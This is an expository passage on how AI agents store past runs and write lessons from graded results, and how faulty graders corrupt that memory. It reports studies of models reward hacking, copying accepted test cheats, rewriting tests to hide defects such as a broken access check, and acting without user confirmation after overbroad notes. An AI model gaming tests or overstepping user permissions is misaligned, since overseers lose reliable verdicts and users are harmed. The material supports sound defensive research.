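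Some models released in late 2026 have low measured rates of cheating. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public comparison on 1 December and reported that the best OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated in 0.7% to 9.5% of its tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the following rates across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
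| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All of these models are recent, so a newer model does not necessarily cheat less. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, while several open-weight models were among the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The open-weight results matter to an operator who wants to continue training an agent, because that often requires open weights.

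Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the results. It also works for the large AI companies, and Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* notes that one of its founders sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The small number of scenarios also limits what the tests can show. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could still cheat in about one in nine similar ones.

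There is also some evidence of improvement at OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested. OpenAI later found, in its own simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks, that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. The company acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show.

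Anthropic has been more cautious about its own models. Its pre-release checks did not reveal the misconduct that appeared in its security incidents, and it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. A low cheating rate at release also applies only to the model as released, so it has to be measured again if an operator trains the model further on a faulty grader.

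## Deciding which past runs an agent may store and reuse

An agent can repeat a wrongly accepted mistake without any retraining if it stores the run and later sees it as an example. Operators have more control over stored runs than over weights, because they can admit, refuse or delete each record separately. But these decisions usually depend on the same fallible verdicts as training does.

The system typically finds the stored tasks most similar to a new one by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. The similarity score doesn't depend on whether a stored run was correct, so a wrong run of a very similar task ranks above a correct run of a less similar one.

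### How closely agents follow their examples

To measure experience-following, Xiong and colleagues calculated two similarities for each task. Input similarity compares the new task with the retrieved one, and output similarity compares the agent's output with the one in the retrieved record. For an agent that writes programs to query hospital data, they measured output similarity with a tool that detects plagiarised code. As the stores of past runs grew and retrieval found closer matches, average input similarity and average output similarity rose together.

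Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this correlation does not prove that the agents were copying. Success rates are better evidence. When a driving agent stored only runs that were close enough to the known answer, it did well on tasks that closely resembled stored ones. When it also stored bad runs, it did much worse on tasks with the same degree of resemblance.

### Four storage rules compared

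Xiong and colleagues tested four storage rules on three agents, using GPT-4o-mini for most of the experiments. The health-records agent answered 2,392 questions about hospital data. The driving agent planned a path for each of 2,000 traffic scenes and succeeded if the path was close enough to the correct one. The network-intrusion agent classified 1,200 samples of network traffic, mostly by type of attack.

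Each agent started with 100 or 180 prepared records. Under the fixed-memory rule, it never added to them. Under the other three rules, it stored every run, only the runs that a language model accepted, or only the runs that a strict gate accepted. The strict gate compared each result with the known answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the final number of records in brackets.

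| Storage rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
| LLM judge | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Strict gate | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

The strict gate gave the best result for every agent. The health-records and driving agents did worse when they stored every run than when they added none. On network intrusion, the first three rules differed by less than a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance with 1,200 tasks.

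In the health-records column, the gate was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. This agent had no separate judge, so its result doesn't show whether an LLM judge makes a good gate. The gate added 1,781 records, although the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the new records were wrong. The agent still did better with this store than with 100 prepared records, probably because the store contained closer matches.

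The other two agents had a separate grading prompt. The driving agent did worse with this judge than with fixed memory, and the network agent got only about five more tasks right out of 1,200. At least a quarter of the runs that the driving judge accepted were failures. These failures may have done more damage because the driving agent saw only one example per task, while the health-records agent saw four and could compare them. The experiments did not test this explanation.

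### Separating copied errors from poor choices

A weak gate can harm an agent by storing wrong runs, or by storing correct runs of tasks that make unhelpful examples. To separate these effects, Xiong and colleagues compared each storage rule for the driving agent with an error-free version, in which the agent retrieved the same examples but with the correct path in place of each stored one. The difference in success therefore comes from errors in the records.

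The error-free version did better from the start under every rule. Its lead grew over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the judge, which is what we would expect if the agent copied errors and then stored the copies. With the strict gate, the lead shrank, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the correct paths. Those records still contained small errors, because the gate accepted any path within a fixed distance of the correct one, but the errors did no lasting harm.

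Once the errors were corrected, the store of runs the judge had accepted worked about as well as the much larger store of every run. The judge's choice of tasks therefore made little difference, and the harm came from the failed runs it accepted. Correcting a failed run may be as useful as finding a successful one, at least where someone can supply the right answer afterwards.

Bad records also do damage when the agent adds no new ones. When the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting records and kept the store fixed, its success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

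### Deleting records

Stores cannot grow forever, and a record that was approved for storage may still turn out to be a poor example. Xiong and colleagues tested two ways of deleting records. Deletion by use removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. Deletion by results waits until the agent has used a record about five times, then deletes it if the average grade on those tasks is too low. They also tested the two together. Their formula would delete only records that fail both checks, but the stores ended up so small that the system must have deleted records that failed either one.

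The same grader decided what to store and what to delete. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with deleting nothing.

| Grader and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, by use | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| LLM judge, by results | +0.7 | −3.0 | −7.6 |
| LLM judge, combined | −1.8 | −1.4 | −6.8 |
| Strict gate, by use | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
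| Strict gate, by results | +3.8 | +0.9 | +4.3 |
| Strict gate, combined | +4.0 | −1.1 | +0.2 |

Deleting records based on their use doesn't require a grader's verdicts, so it cannot add grading errors. It removed between 60% and 85% of the records and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points, so most stored runs were apparently of little use to the agents.

Whether deleting records by their results helps depends on the grader. For the network agent, it raised accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67% with the strict gate but cut it from 60.67% to 53.08% with the judge. When a judge wrongly fails a task, the average score of every record the agent used on it falls, so good examples get deleted. Wrong passes raise those averages and keep bad examples in storage.

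The judge's pass rate would not have revealed this problem, because the judge accepted more runs while the network agent's accuracy fell by 7.6 points. The agent's store ended with 1,115 records, compared with 1,083 without deletion, so the judge must have accepted at least 1,015 runs instead of 983.

With a reliable grader, deleting records that led to poor results can also remove correct records that mislead the agent. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records often came from tasks that looked similar to the new task but led to a different output. They call this misaligned experience replay. Checking a single run cannot detect it, because the record is a bad example only for other tasks.

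The researchers also limited the health-records agent to 100 stored records. With a strict gate, it still did better than with fixed memory, which suggests that the content of the store mattered more than its size. In another test, where tasks arrived in three blocks of different kinds, the agent did better with combined deletion than with deletion by results alone. This may be because deletion by results alone kept records from earlier blocks that had too few new uses to lower their averages.

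### Results with stronger models

Xiong and colleagues repeated part of the driving experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The strict gate again improved the agent over time. They did not test the LLM judge with these models, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would detect an incorrect example.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested stored runs with three newer open models in text-based simulators of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. One agent kept its past runs and their outcomes. After ten rounds of practice, it did better than an agent without memory in all nine combinations of model and task, by 4.7 to 23.3 percentage points.

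The two studies made different comparisons, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that storing everything does harm. Xiong and colleagues compared a growing store with a fixed set of prepared records, while Wang and colleagues compared it with no memory. Outcome labels in such simulators are also usually reliable, because the software can check whether the agent reached the goal. The newer models may also be better at using flawed examples, but neither study tests this separately.

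Failed runs can be useful if the system knows that they failed. Wang and colleagues propose a design in which the agent can choose to turn failed runs into warnings for the current task, and it discards the warnings afterwards. The design beat plain retrieval in all nine combinations, but it also used successful runs in several ways, so the warnings may not explain the gain. The design depends on correct verdicts, because a false pass would put a failed run among the examples to imitate.

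Other developers have responded by storing short tips instead of whole runs. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) cites the results of Xiong and colleagues as a reason to do this, and its tips state when they apply. Errors can still enter when the agent writes the tips.

### Whether a grader's taste passes through memory

A stored answer can be correct and still reflect a grader's preference. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested this with a grader that favoured long answers. An agent wrote four answers to each question, and the system stored the one the grader scored highest. A second agent then answered new questions with stored answers in its prompt. Liu compared its outputs with those it produced when an unbiased grader had chosen the stored answers.

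With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance between the two sets of outputs was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). It fell to 2.03 when a language model first merged and summarised the stored answers, which probably removed much of the extra length. With the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the distance was 0.00, although Liu ran Claude only once.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Liu describes grader scores from 0 to 1 and defines the measure as a distance between their distributions, which cannot exceed 1, so the reported 13.18 does not fit that definition. If the unit is words, 13.18 is small compared with the length of the stored answers, which averaged 298 words with the biased grader and 290 without it. Other experiments in the paper with a fully biased store gave distances of 9.7 and 6.82. The exact zeros are also surprising, because different examples would normally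 change the length of at least some answers. The newer models may have ignored the stored answers, or something may have gone wrong with the measurement.

A preference for answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. An earlier exploratory run produced a distance of 11.45, but Liu could not reproduce this result and does not treat it as a finding.

Liu also reports finding no share of biased records low enough to have no effect. The lowest share tested was 20%, where the distance was 1.2, with no confidence interval. If the agent sees five examples drawn at random from a store with 20% biased records, it has a 67% chance of seeing at least one biased record. At 1%, the chance would be 5%. The experiment therefore does not show whether a small share of biased records matters. The results for newer models also give some reason to doubt that length preferences spread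 widely.

### When good feedback rewards bad service

Outside benchmarks, the grade for a run is often a customer's rating or some other sign of satisfaction. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied what happens when such feedback favours actions the operator does not want. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request.

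In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had earned good feedback before, even when it harmed the user or the business. Without the feedback history, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe answer. One medical agent that had earned good feedback by reassuring people suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, these rates measure how strongly agents respond to misleading feedback, not how often it occurs. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then became much less safe. In the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings.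 This was a simulation with only ten test requests at each point, so the cause is plausible but not firmly established.

A gate that keeps only highly rated runs would make this problem worse, because it would store the run that gave the refund and discard one that politely refused it. The rating may measure the customer's satisfaction accurately and still be a false pass, because the operator wanted something else. For this kind of work, the gate has to consider the feedback and also check the action against the refund policy or the medical facts.

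When Shao and colleagues told the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, the average unsafe rate in the feedback cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

They also found that memory can weaken an agent's safety without any misleading feedback about safety. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With these in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The reference-only instruction raised this to 66.9%. Comparing the agent with and without memory does not show whether the strategies themselves caused the drop or any long text about completing coding tasks would have had a similar effect. Either way, an operator should repeat safety tests with the store filled, because results from an empty store may not apply.

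### Shortcuts that a test has accepted

Shared stores add another risk, since one agent's false pass can become an example for all the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which coding agents worked on problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The agents had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs and to report tasks they could not complete. Agents in teams could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round. The file labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so code that cheated received a false pass.

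Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the agents wrote the shared code themselves, and problems that were easy to cheat on would have produced both more examples and more cheating. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the file contained, and the same model's cheating rate rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the file to 96% with one.

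The 44% was high partly because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, this explanation of the grader was enough to produce the first cheats. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading only that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

Models varied widely. With one accepted cheat in the file, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents did, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view. But the choice of model alone is not a reliable safeguard. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that even agents built on small open models could lead stronger closed models to cheat. According to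 Vaid, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in their results.

#### Rejected work still teaches the method

Vaid then replaced the automatic label with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The label affects copying, but the code also shows the agent how to pass a test that honest work cannot pass. A gate should therefore keep rejected runs out of the agent's view unless the system has a specific use for them, although Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

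General cautions had little effect. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that the file was only for information reduced the cheating rate from 86% to 80%. A note that the test was faulty reduced it to 44%. The same note had less effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, where cheating fell from 95% to 81%. If a record with a wrong verdict has to be kept, an operator who knows why the verdict is wrong should add the reason to the record.

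When an honest teammate warned about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that was already labelled as accepted. Checking a run before storing it is therefore likely to work better than adding a warning afterwards.

#### What carries over to later tasks

Most of these experiments test copying from teammates, but a persistent agent often sees its own past work. Vaid showed some agents the accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Agents were thus nearly as likely to copy their own false passes as a teammate's.

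Seeing an accepted cheat had a larger effect on new problems when the agent still had the earlier conversation in its context. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated again on the next, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

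These conditions were extreme. The file contained solutions to the same problem, the closest match retrieval could find, and an honest agent could not pass. In ordinary work, a correct solution usually passes too, so an agent has less reason to copy a shortcut. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how a false pass spreads than of how often one arises.

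### What each storage rule costs

Whether to store an agent's own runs depends on how many of them are right and on how much a bad example hurts. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks with a fixed store of checked records. With a close match from its own past runs, it succeeds 60% of the time if the stored run is right and 20% if it is wrong. If a share s of the new records is right, its success rate is

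0.2 + 0.4s

The new records help only if more than half of them are right. The share that are right is the gate's precision, which depends on how often the agent succeeds. The precision and the agent's success rate affect each other until both settle, as the next table shows.

| Storage rule | New records that are right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | none added | 40% |
| Store everything | 33% | 33% |
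| Judge that accepts 90% of good runs and 70% of bad ones | 43% | 37% |
| Judge that accepts 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones | 84% | 54% |
| Perfect gate | 100% | 60% |

The weak judge is better than no gate but still makes the agent worse than it was with fixed memory. To avoid this, a judge that accepts 90% of good runs must accept fewer than 60% of bad ones. The agent's success rates used here are invented. An operator would have to measure the real ones by giving the agent known-good and known-bad examples on a set of test tasks.

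Fixed memory is the safest choice while nobody knows the gate's error rates. But it prevents the agent from learning from its past runs, and the health-records agent did 22 percentage points worse with fixed memory than with a strict gate. The loss is small when the prepared records already cover most tasks, and grows as the work changes.

Storing every run requires no grader, but it makes sense only if the agent is nearly always right, or if the recorded outcomes are reliable and the system treats failed runs as failures rather than as examples to follow. An LLM judge costs little per run and can help when few stored runs match the task. The operator should check the judge's verdicts against known outcomes before using them to delete stored runs based on their results. Otherwise, the judge can delete the records that would have corrected its mistakes.

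A strict gate is the most reliable option, but in most real work it requires people to check the runs. The operator can give them fewer to check by having a judge filter the runs first. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, the better judge in the table leaves people 410 of 1,000 runs to check and rejects 30 good ones. The system can also save evidence with each record to make checking quicker. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) has a model cite later events that show each key decision was necessary for success. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes a proposal to attach verifier signals to records, so that a system can decide what to do with accidental successes.

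People could also check records after the agent has begun using them. With the LLM gate, deletion by use cut the health-records store from 1,881 records to 379, and performance fell by about one percentage point. Reviewing 379 records is far less work than reviewing 2,392 runs, and these are the records the agent retrieves. But the agent may copy a bad record before anyone reviews it, so this approach suits work where mistakes are easy to reverse. For payments, medical advice or changes to live systems, people have to check each record before the agent first reuses it.

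## Checking the lessons an agent writes from its results

To turn a stored run into a lesson, an agent has to decide why the run succeeded or failed and when the lesson will apply again. A pass or fail grade is not enough to answer either question, and a wrong answer to either can mislead the agent on tasks that look nothing like the original.

A good written lesson can help an agent more than rereading its last attempt alone. On 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues compared an agent that could reread its last attempt with one that had also written a reflection on it. The reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. The experiment graded each attempt against reference answers, which many working agents don't have.

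Bad lessons have three main causes, and a better grader removes only one of them.

| Fault | Example | Would a perfect grader prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is wrong | A test passes broken code, and the agent records why its method works | Yes |
| The verdict is right, but the result was luck | A reliable tool fails once because of a network fault, and the agent decides to avoid it | No |
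| The verdict is right, but the rule is too broad | The agent correctly updates an outdated test, and concludes that it should update any test that fails | No |

### When the verdict is wrong

Shinn and colleagues' programming agent checks its code with tests it writes itself. It solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar set, it solved 77%, below GPT-4's 80%. The agent's tests may explain the difference, since 1.4% of the solutions that passed them were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP.

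These figures are the share of passing solutions that were wrong (1 minus precision), not the share of wrong solutions that passed, although Shinn and colleagues call them false-positive rates. If 80% of solutions were right before testing, a pass multiplied the odds that a solution was right by about 18 on HumanEval but only by about 1.3 on MBPP. The agent therefore learned very little from a pass on MBPP. The comparison does not prove that weak tests caused the loss, because the two benchmarks may differ in other ways.

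This agent reflected only after failures, so a false pass ended the attempt without producing a lesson. Many later systems also write lessons from successes. If they used the same tests, about one in six of their success lessons on MBPP would be based on faulty programs that had passed, compared with about one in 70 on HumanEval.

Even without a false fail, an agent can correct a mistake it did not make. *Lessons from Luck* cites a study by Su Wang and colleagues of systems that revise an agent's instructions and tools. Some of these systems added safeguards against failures that had never happened, for example when the systems' own instructions were written as if something had gone wrong.

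### When the result was luck

A correct verdict can also mislead an agent, because good methods sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes work. *Lessons from Luck* isolated this effect by assigning the outcomes. The researcher created 256 simulated tasks, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. In a log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

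In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools, and the researcher set the outcome to either a success or a temporary error. A language model then wrote a lesson from this run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system with one instruction for successes and another for failures.

A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. The session received the log, the previous result and one stored item, so it always had the evidence to choose correctly. The stored item was either the lesson from that result, the lesson from the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. The researcher published the plan, code and tasks before the main experiment, in which eleven models gave 90,084 answers.

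After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With either the irrelevant fact or the lesson from a success, they chose it 0.4% of the time. To find the lesson's own effect, the study also subtracts the rates after a success, which were 0.1% with both the matching lesson and the irrelevant fact:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

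The 95% confidence interval is 9.7 to 12.6 points. The lesson had almost no effect without the reported failure. When models read the same lesson after the better tool succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. No condition repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice.

Switching tools after a failure isn't always a mistake, because the tool may still be broken. In half of the tasks, the log stated that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the rest. Only the 4.2-point effect is clearly an error.

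The harm from choosing the worse tool depends on how much less often it succeeds. If the better tool succeeds 85% of the time and the worse one 60%, choosing the worse one in 11.6% of runs lowers the success rate by about 3 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max, the most affected model, chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, which would lower the rate by about 10 points. These reductions apply only to the run after a chance failure.

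Lucky successes did far less harm. After the worse tool had succeeded, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. But the log still showed that the other tool was better, so an agent without one might be easier to mislead.

#### What the misleading lessons looked like

In one lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max advised switching to the other backup tool if the first one failed during a run. The advice was sensible, but in the next session the agent applied it to the start of a new run and chose the worse tool first. A reviewer who read only the lesson might have approved it.

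Searching the lessons for suspicious recommendations would not have identified the vulnerable models either. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of the lessons it wrote from chance failures, but never chose that tool after reading them. In one of these lessons, it noted that a single failure was normal for a tool that fails about one run in eight. Grok 4.7 named the worse tool in 0% of its lessons, but chose it 10.5% of the time.

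A test with planted instructions can also miss bad lessons that the agent writes itself. Kimi K3 never followed the planted instructions to use the worse tool, but its own lessons led it to choose that tool after 12.5% of the failures that happened by chance.

#### Changing the writer's instructions

After a failed run, ReasoningBank instructs the lesson writer to work out why the run failed and how to prevent another such failure. This assumes the agent did something wrong. The study tested two alternatives. One added a three-sentence note with instructions to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. The other used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change.

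The table shows the percentage of the time that models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. It lists the six models with a clear effect.

| Model | Original instructions | With the note | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
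| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

The neutral instruction worked better on average, but not for every model, so an operator has to test the wording with the model that will use it. Every failure in the study was temporary, so either alternative might also make an agent slower to notice that a tool has really broken. The models read only one lesson, once, and nobody has replicated the study.

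### A correct answer without the work behind it

Some lucky successes come from the way a benchmark grades its tasks. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on web tasks, including some where nothing matches the request and the reference answer is "N/A". The benchmark's checker accepted at least 192 attempts at such tasks in which the agent gave no answer. These were false passes if the task includes the search, but lucky successes if it includes only the answer.

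In an early version of the researchers' memory system, one task was to find which repositories with more than 100 stars the user had contributed to. The model that wrote the lesson had access to the reference answer, "N/A", and advised agents to answer "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold. The advice is literally correct, but on three related tasks, agents retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A" when the correct answers were repositories. All eight attempts at each task failed.

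A later version of the system produced a lesson about how to search: open the project list, select the user's own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. With this lesson, the agent completed the same three tasks, and a fourth, in all eight attempts.

Between these versions, the researchers had excluded lucky successes from the good examples that the writer compared with failures, and had stopped giving the writer the reference answer. Either change alone might have solved the problem, so the case does not show which one did. The 24 failures and 24 successes on the three tasks also came from only two lessons, so they are much weaker evidence than 48 independent results would be.

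The finished system uses an LLM judge to look for lucky successes. It flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted attempts, or about 5%. Two people checked a sample and reached a clear, shared verdict on 194 attempts. They confirmed 86 of the 94 flagged ones and found 3 lucky successes among the 100 the judge had labelled genuine. Weighted by website, these results suggest that about 7% of all accepted attempts were lucky and that the judge missed a third of them. The estimate of missed cases is rough because it is based on only three such cases.

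When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with the benchmark's own pass/fail labels, success rates fell by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points across five websites. The largest drop was on the site with the most "N/A" cases. Removing the judge also removed its written explanations of failures, so the experiment does not isolate the value of detecting lucky successes.

### When the rule is too broad

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied bad lessons that did not come from grading errors. In one experiment, agents repaired outdated tests. The code was correct and protected from changes, so updating the test was the right fix. After ten such sessions, the agents received tasks in which the test was correct and the protected code contained a broken safeguard, such as a faulty access check. The right response was now to leave the test alone and report the problem.

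The table shows how often agents changed the test so that it no longer detected the defect, in per cent.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of earlier sessions | Agent's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 44.7 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

The transcripts covered the same sessions as the notes but did less harm, so turning the sessions into a general rule probably caused much of the damage. Each figure for notes covers 600 attempts but only six sets of notes, so it is less certain than a figure from 600 independent attempts. Fable 5's rates are low partly because its safety filter ended many sessions.

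In 79% of the cases where agents hid a defect, they changed the test's expected result to match the faulty output. One altered test required the system to let users with an unknown role delete data, so a later repair of the access check would fail the test. An agent that follows a bad lesson can therefore damage its own grader, which then returns wrong verdicts on later work.

The notes also affected behaviour on a public benchmark whose tests contradict the task descriptions, so agents can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's rose only from 18% to 19%.

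In another experiment, which involved no verdicts, a user told an agent doing minor clean-up jobs that it did not need to keep asking for confirmation. Across five models, a judge rated 93% of the resulting notes as broader than the user's instruction. The agents then worked on much higher-stakes simulated tasks, where they should have checked with the user before acting. Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in about 80% of attempts with its notes, compared with less than 1% without memory. Fable 5 did so in about 5%.

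Wording the notes narrowly gave little protection. Notes rated in the lower three of five levels of breadth still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. Transcripts also increased unsafe actions, though usually less than notes did. An agent can therefore apply even an accurate memory too widely.

Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks to fall outside the scope of the notes and loaded the notes into every session, so their rates measure how strongly agents follow such notes, not how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Most of the models they tested came from one company.

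### Checks to make before saving a lesson

#### Repeat the run

Repeating runs reduces the influence of luck. Suppose a method works 90% of the time. In 1,000 runs it will fail about 100 times by chance, and each failure could lead the agent to write a lesson against the method. If the agent repeats every failed run and writes a lesson only when the second run fails too, it will write only about 10 such lessons.

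This calculation assumes that runs fail independently. During an outage, the second run would fail for the same reason as the first. Repeating a run also can't correct a systematic grading error. To repeat tasks such as payments safely, the agent would need a test copy of the system.

Song and colleagues ran each task eight times before writing a lesson, but they did not measure how the number of attempts affected the results, so the benefit of repetition alone is untested.

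#### Compare successes with failures

There is more direct evidence for comparing attempts. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol on web tasks to test two ways of writing lessons from attempts at the same task. Without memory, the agent succeeded 64.2% of the time. Its success rate fell to 61.3% when each attempt was summarised separately and rose to 70.1% when the attempts were compared. The two methods may also have produced lessons that differed in number and length, which could explain part of the difference.

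Lessons seem to help most when they come from tasks with both successes and failures. On average, lessons raised later success by 3.3 percentage points when all eight attempts at a task had failed, 13.0 points when most had failed, and 23.0 points when most had succeeded. These groups contained different tasks, so the results do not prove that the mix of successes and failures caused the gains.

The comparison still depends on the judge's verdicts. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones. Out of eight attempts, the judge will accept about three on average, and one of those will be a failure. The writer may then look for what that failure has in common with the two real successes.

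A new lesson can also conflict with older ones. In the same experiments, replacing outdated lessons raised the success rate from 70.1% to 72.9%. Letting the model freely rewrite its stored lessons lowered it to 54.6%, well below the rate without memory. It is therefore safer to replace a specific lesson and leave the others unchanged.

#### Record the evidence and scope

An agent can save a lesson together with the number of runs behind it, the grader that judged them and the conditions in which the lesson applies. A reviewer can then see whether the lesson rests on a single failure or one weak test. None of these experiments tested such a record as a separate safeguard. The closest evidence is that chance failures had a smaller effect when the log stated that failures were independent.

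An agent may apply a lesson outside its stated scope. In Song and colleagues' system, each lesson describes when to use it, and the agent can decline all of them. When the store contained no lesson from the same type of task, the agent still chose an unrelated lesson 38% of the time instead of declining. For deletions, payments and changes to tests, an operator should therefore enforce permissions outside the model instead of relying on a lesson's wording.

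#### Keep the reference answer from the writer

Hiding the answer from the writer of a lesson forces it to describe how to find the answer, when it might otherwise just record it. The "N/A" case is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others, so this check also hasn't been tested directly.

Removing the answer from the lesson writer's prompt may not be enough, because a judge that has seen the answer can reveal it in an explanation. In one shopping task, the agent failed in all eight attempts to work out how much a customer had spent on food. The judge explained that the agent had left out an item and part of the shipping cost. The resulting lesson advised agents to include each item's share of shipping. On a second task, agents succeeded in all eight attempts with this lesson and in none without memory. On a third task, agents with the lesson failed every time because the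 benchmark did not accept an equal division of the shipping cost. The lesson may have reflected how the benchmark counted spending in some tasks rather than a reliable way to answer such questions.

An operator who hides the reference therefore has to keep it out of the judge's explanations too. Lessons seem to be useful even when the judge can't see the reference. On 500 software tasks, Song and colleagues' system raised GPT-5.6's success rate from 81.5% to 88.5%, even though its judge saw neither the reference solution nor the official result.

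## Adding, testing and retiring reusable skills

A skill is easier to test than a lesson because it is a procedure the agent can run on tasks with known results. Testing also matters more for a skill, since an agent may repeat a faulty one on every matching task and build newer skills on it. Most of the decisions a system makes about a skill depend on a grader.

### Where verdicts enter a skill's life

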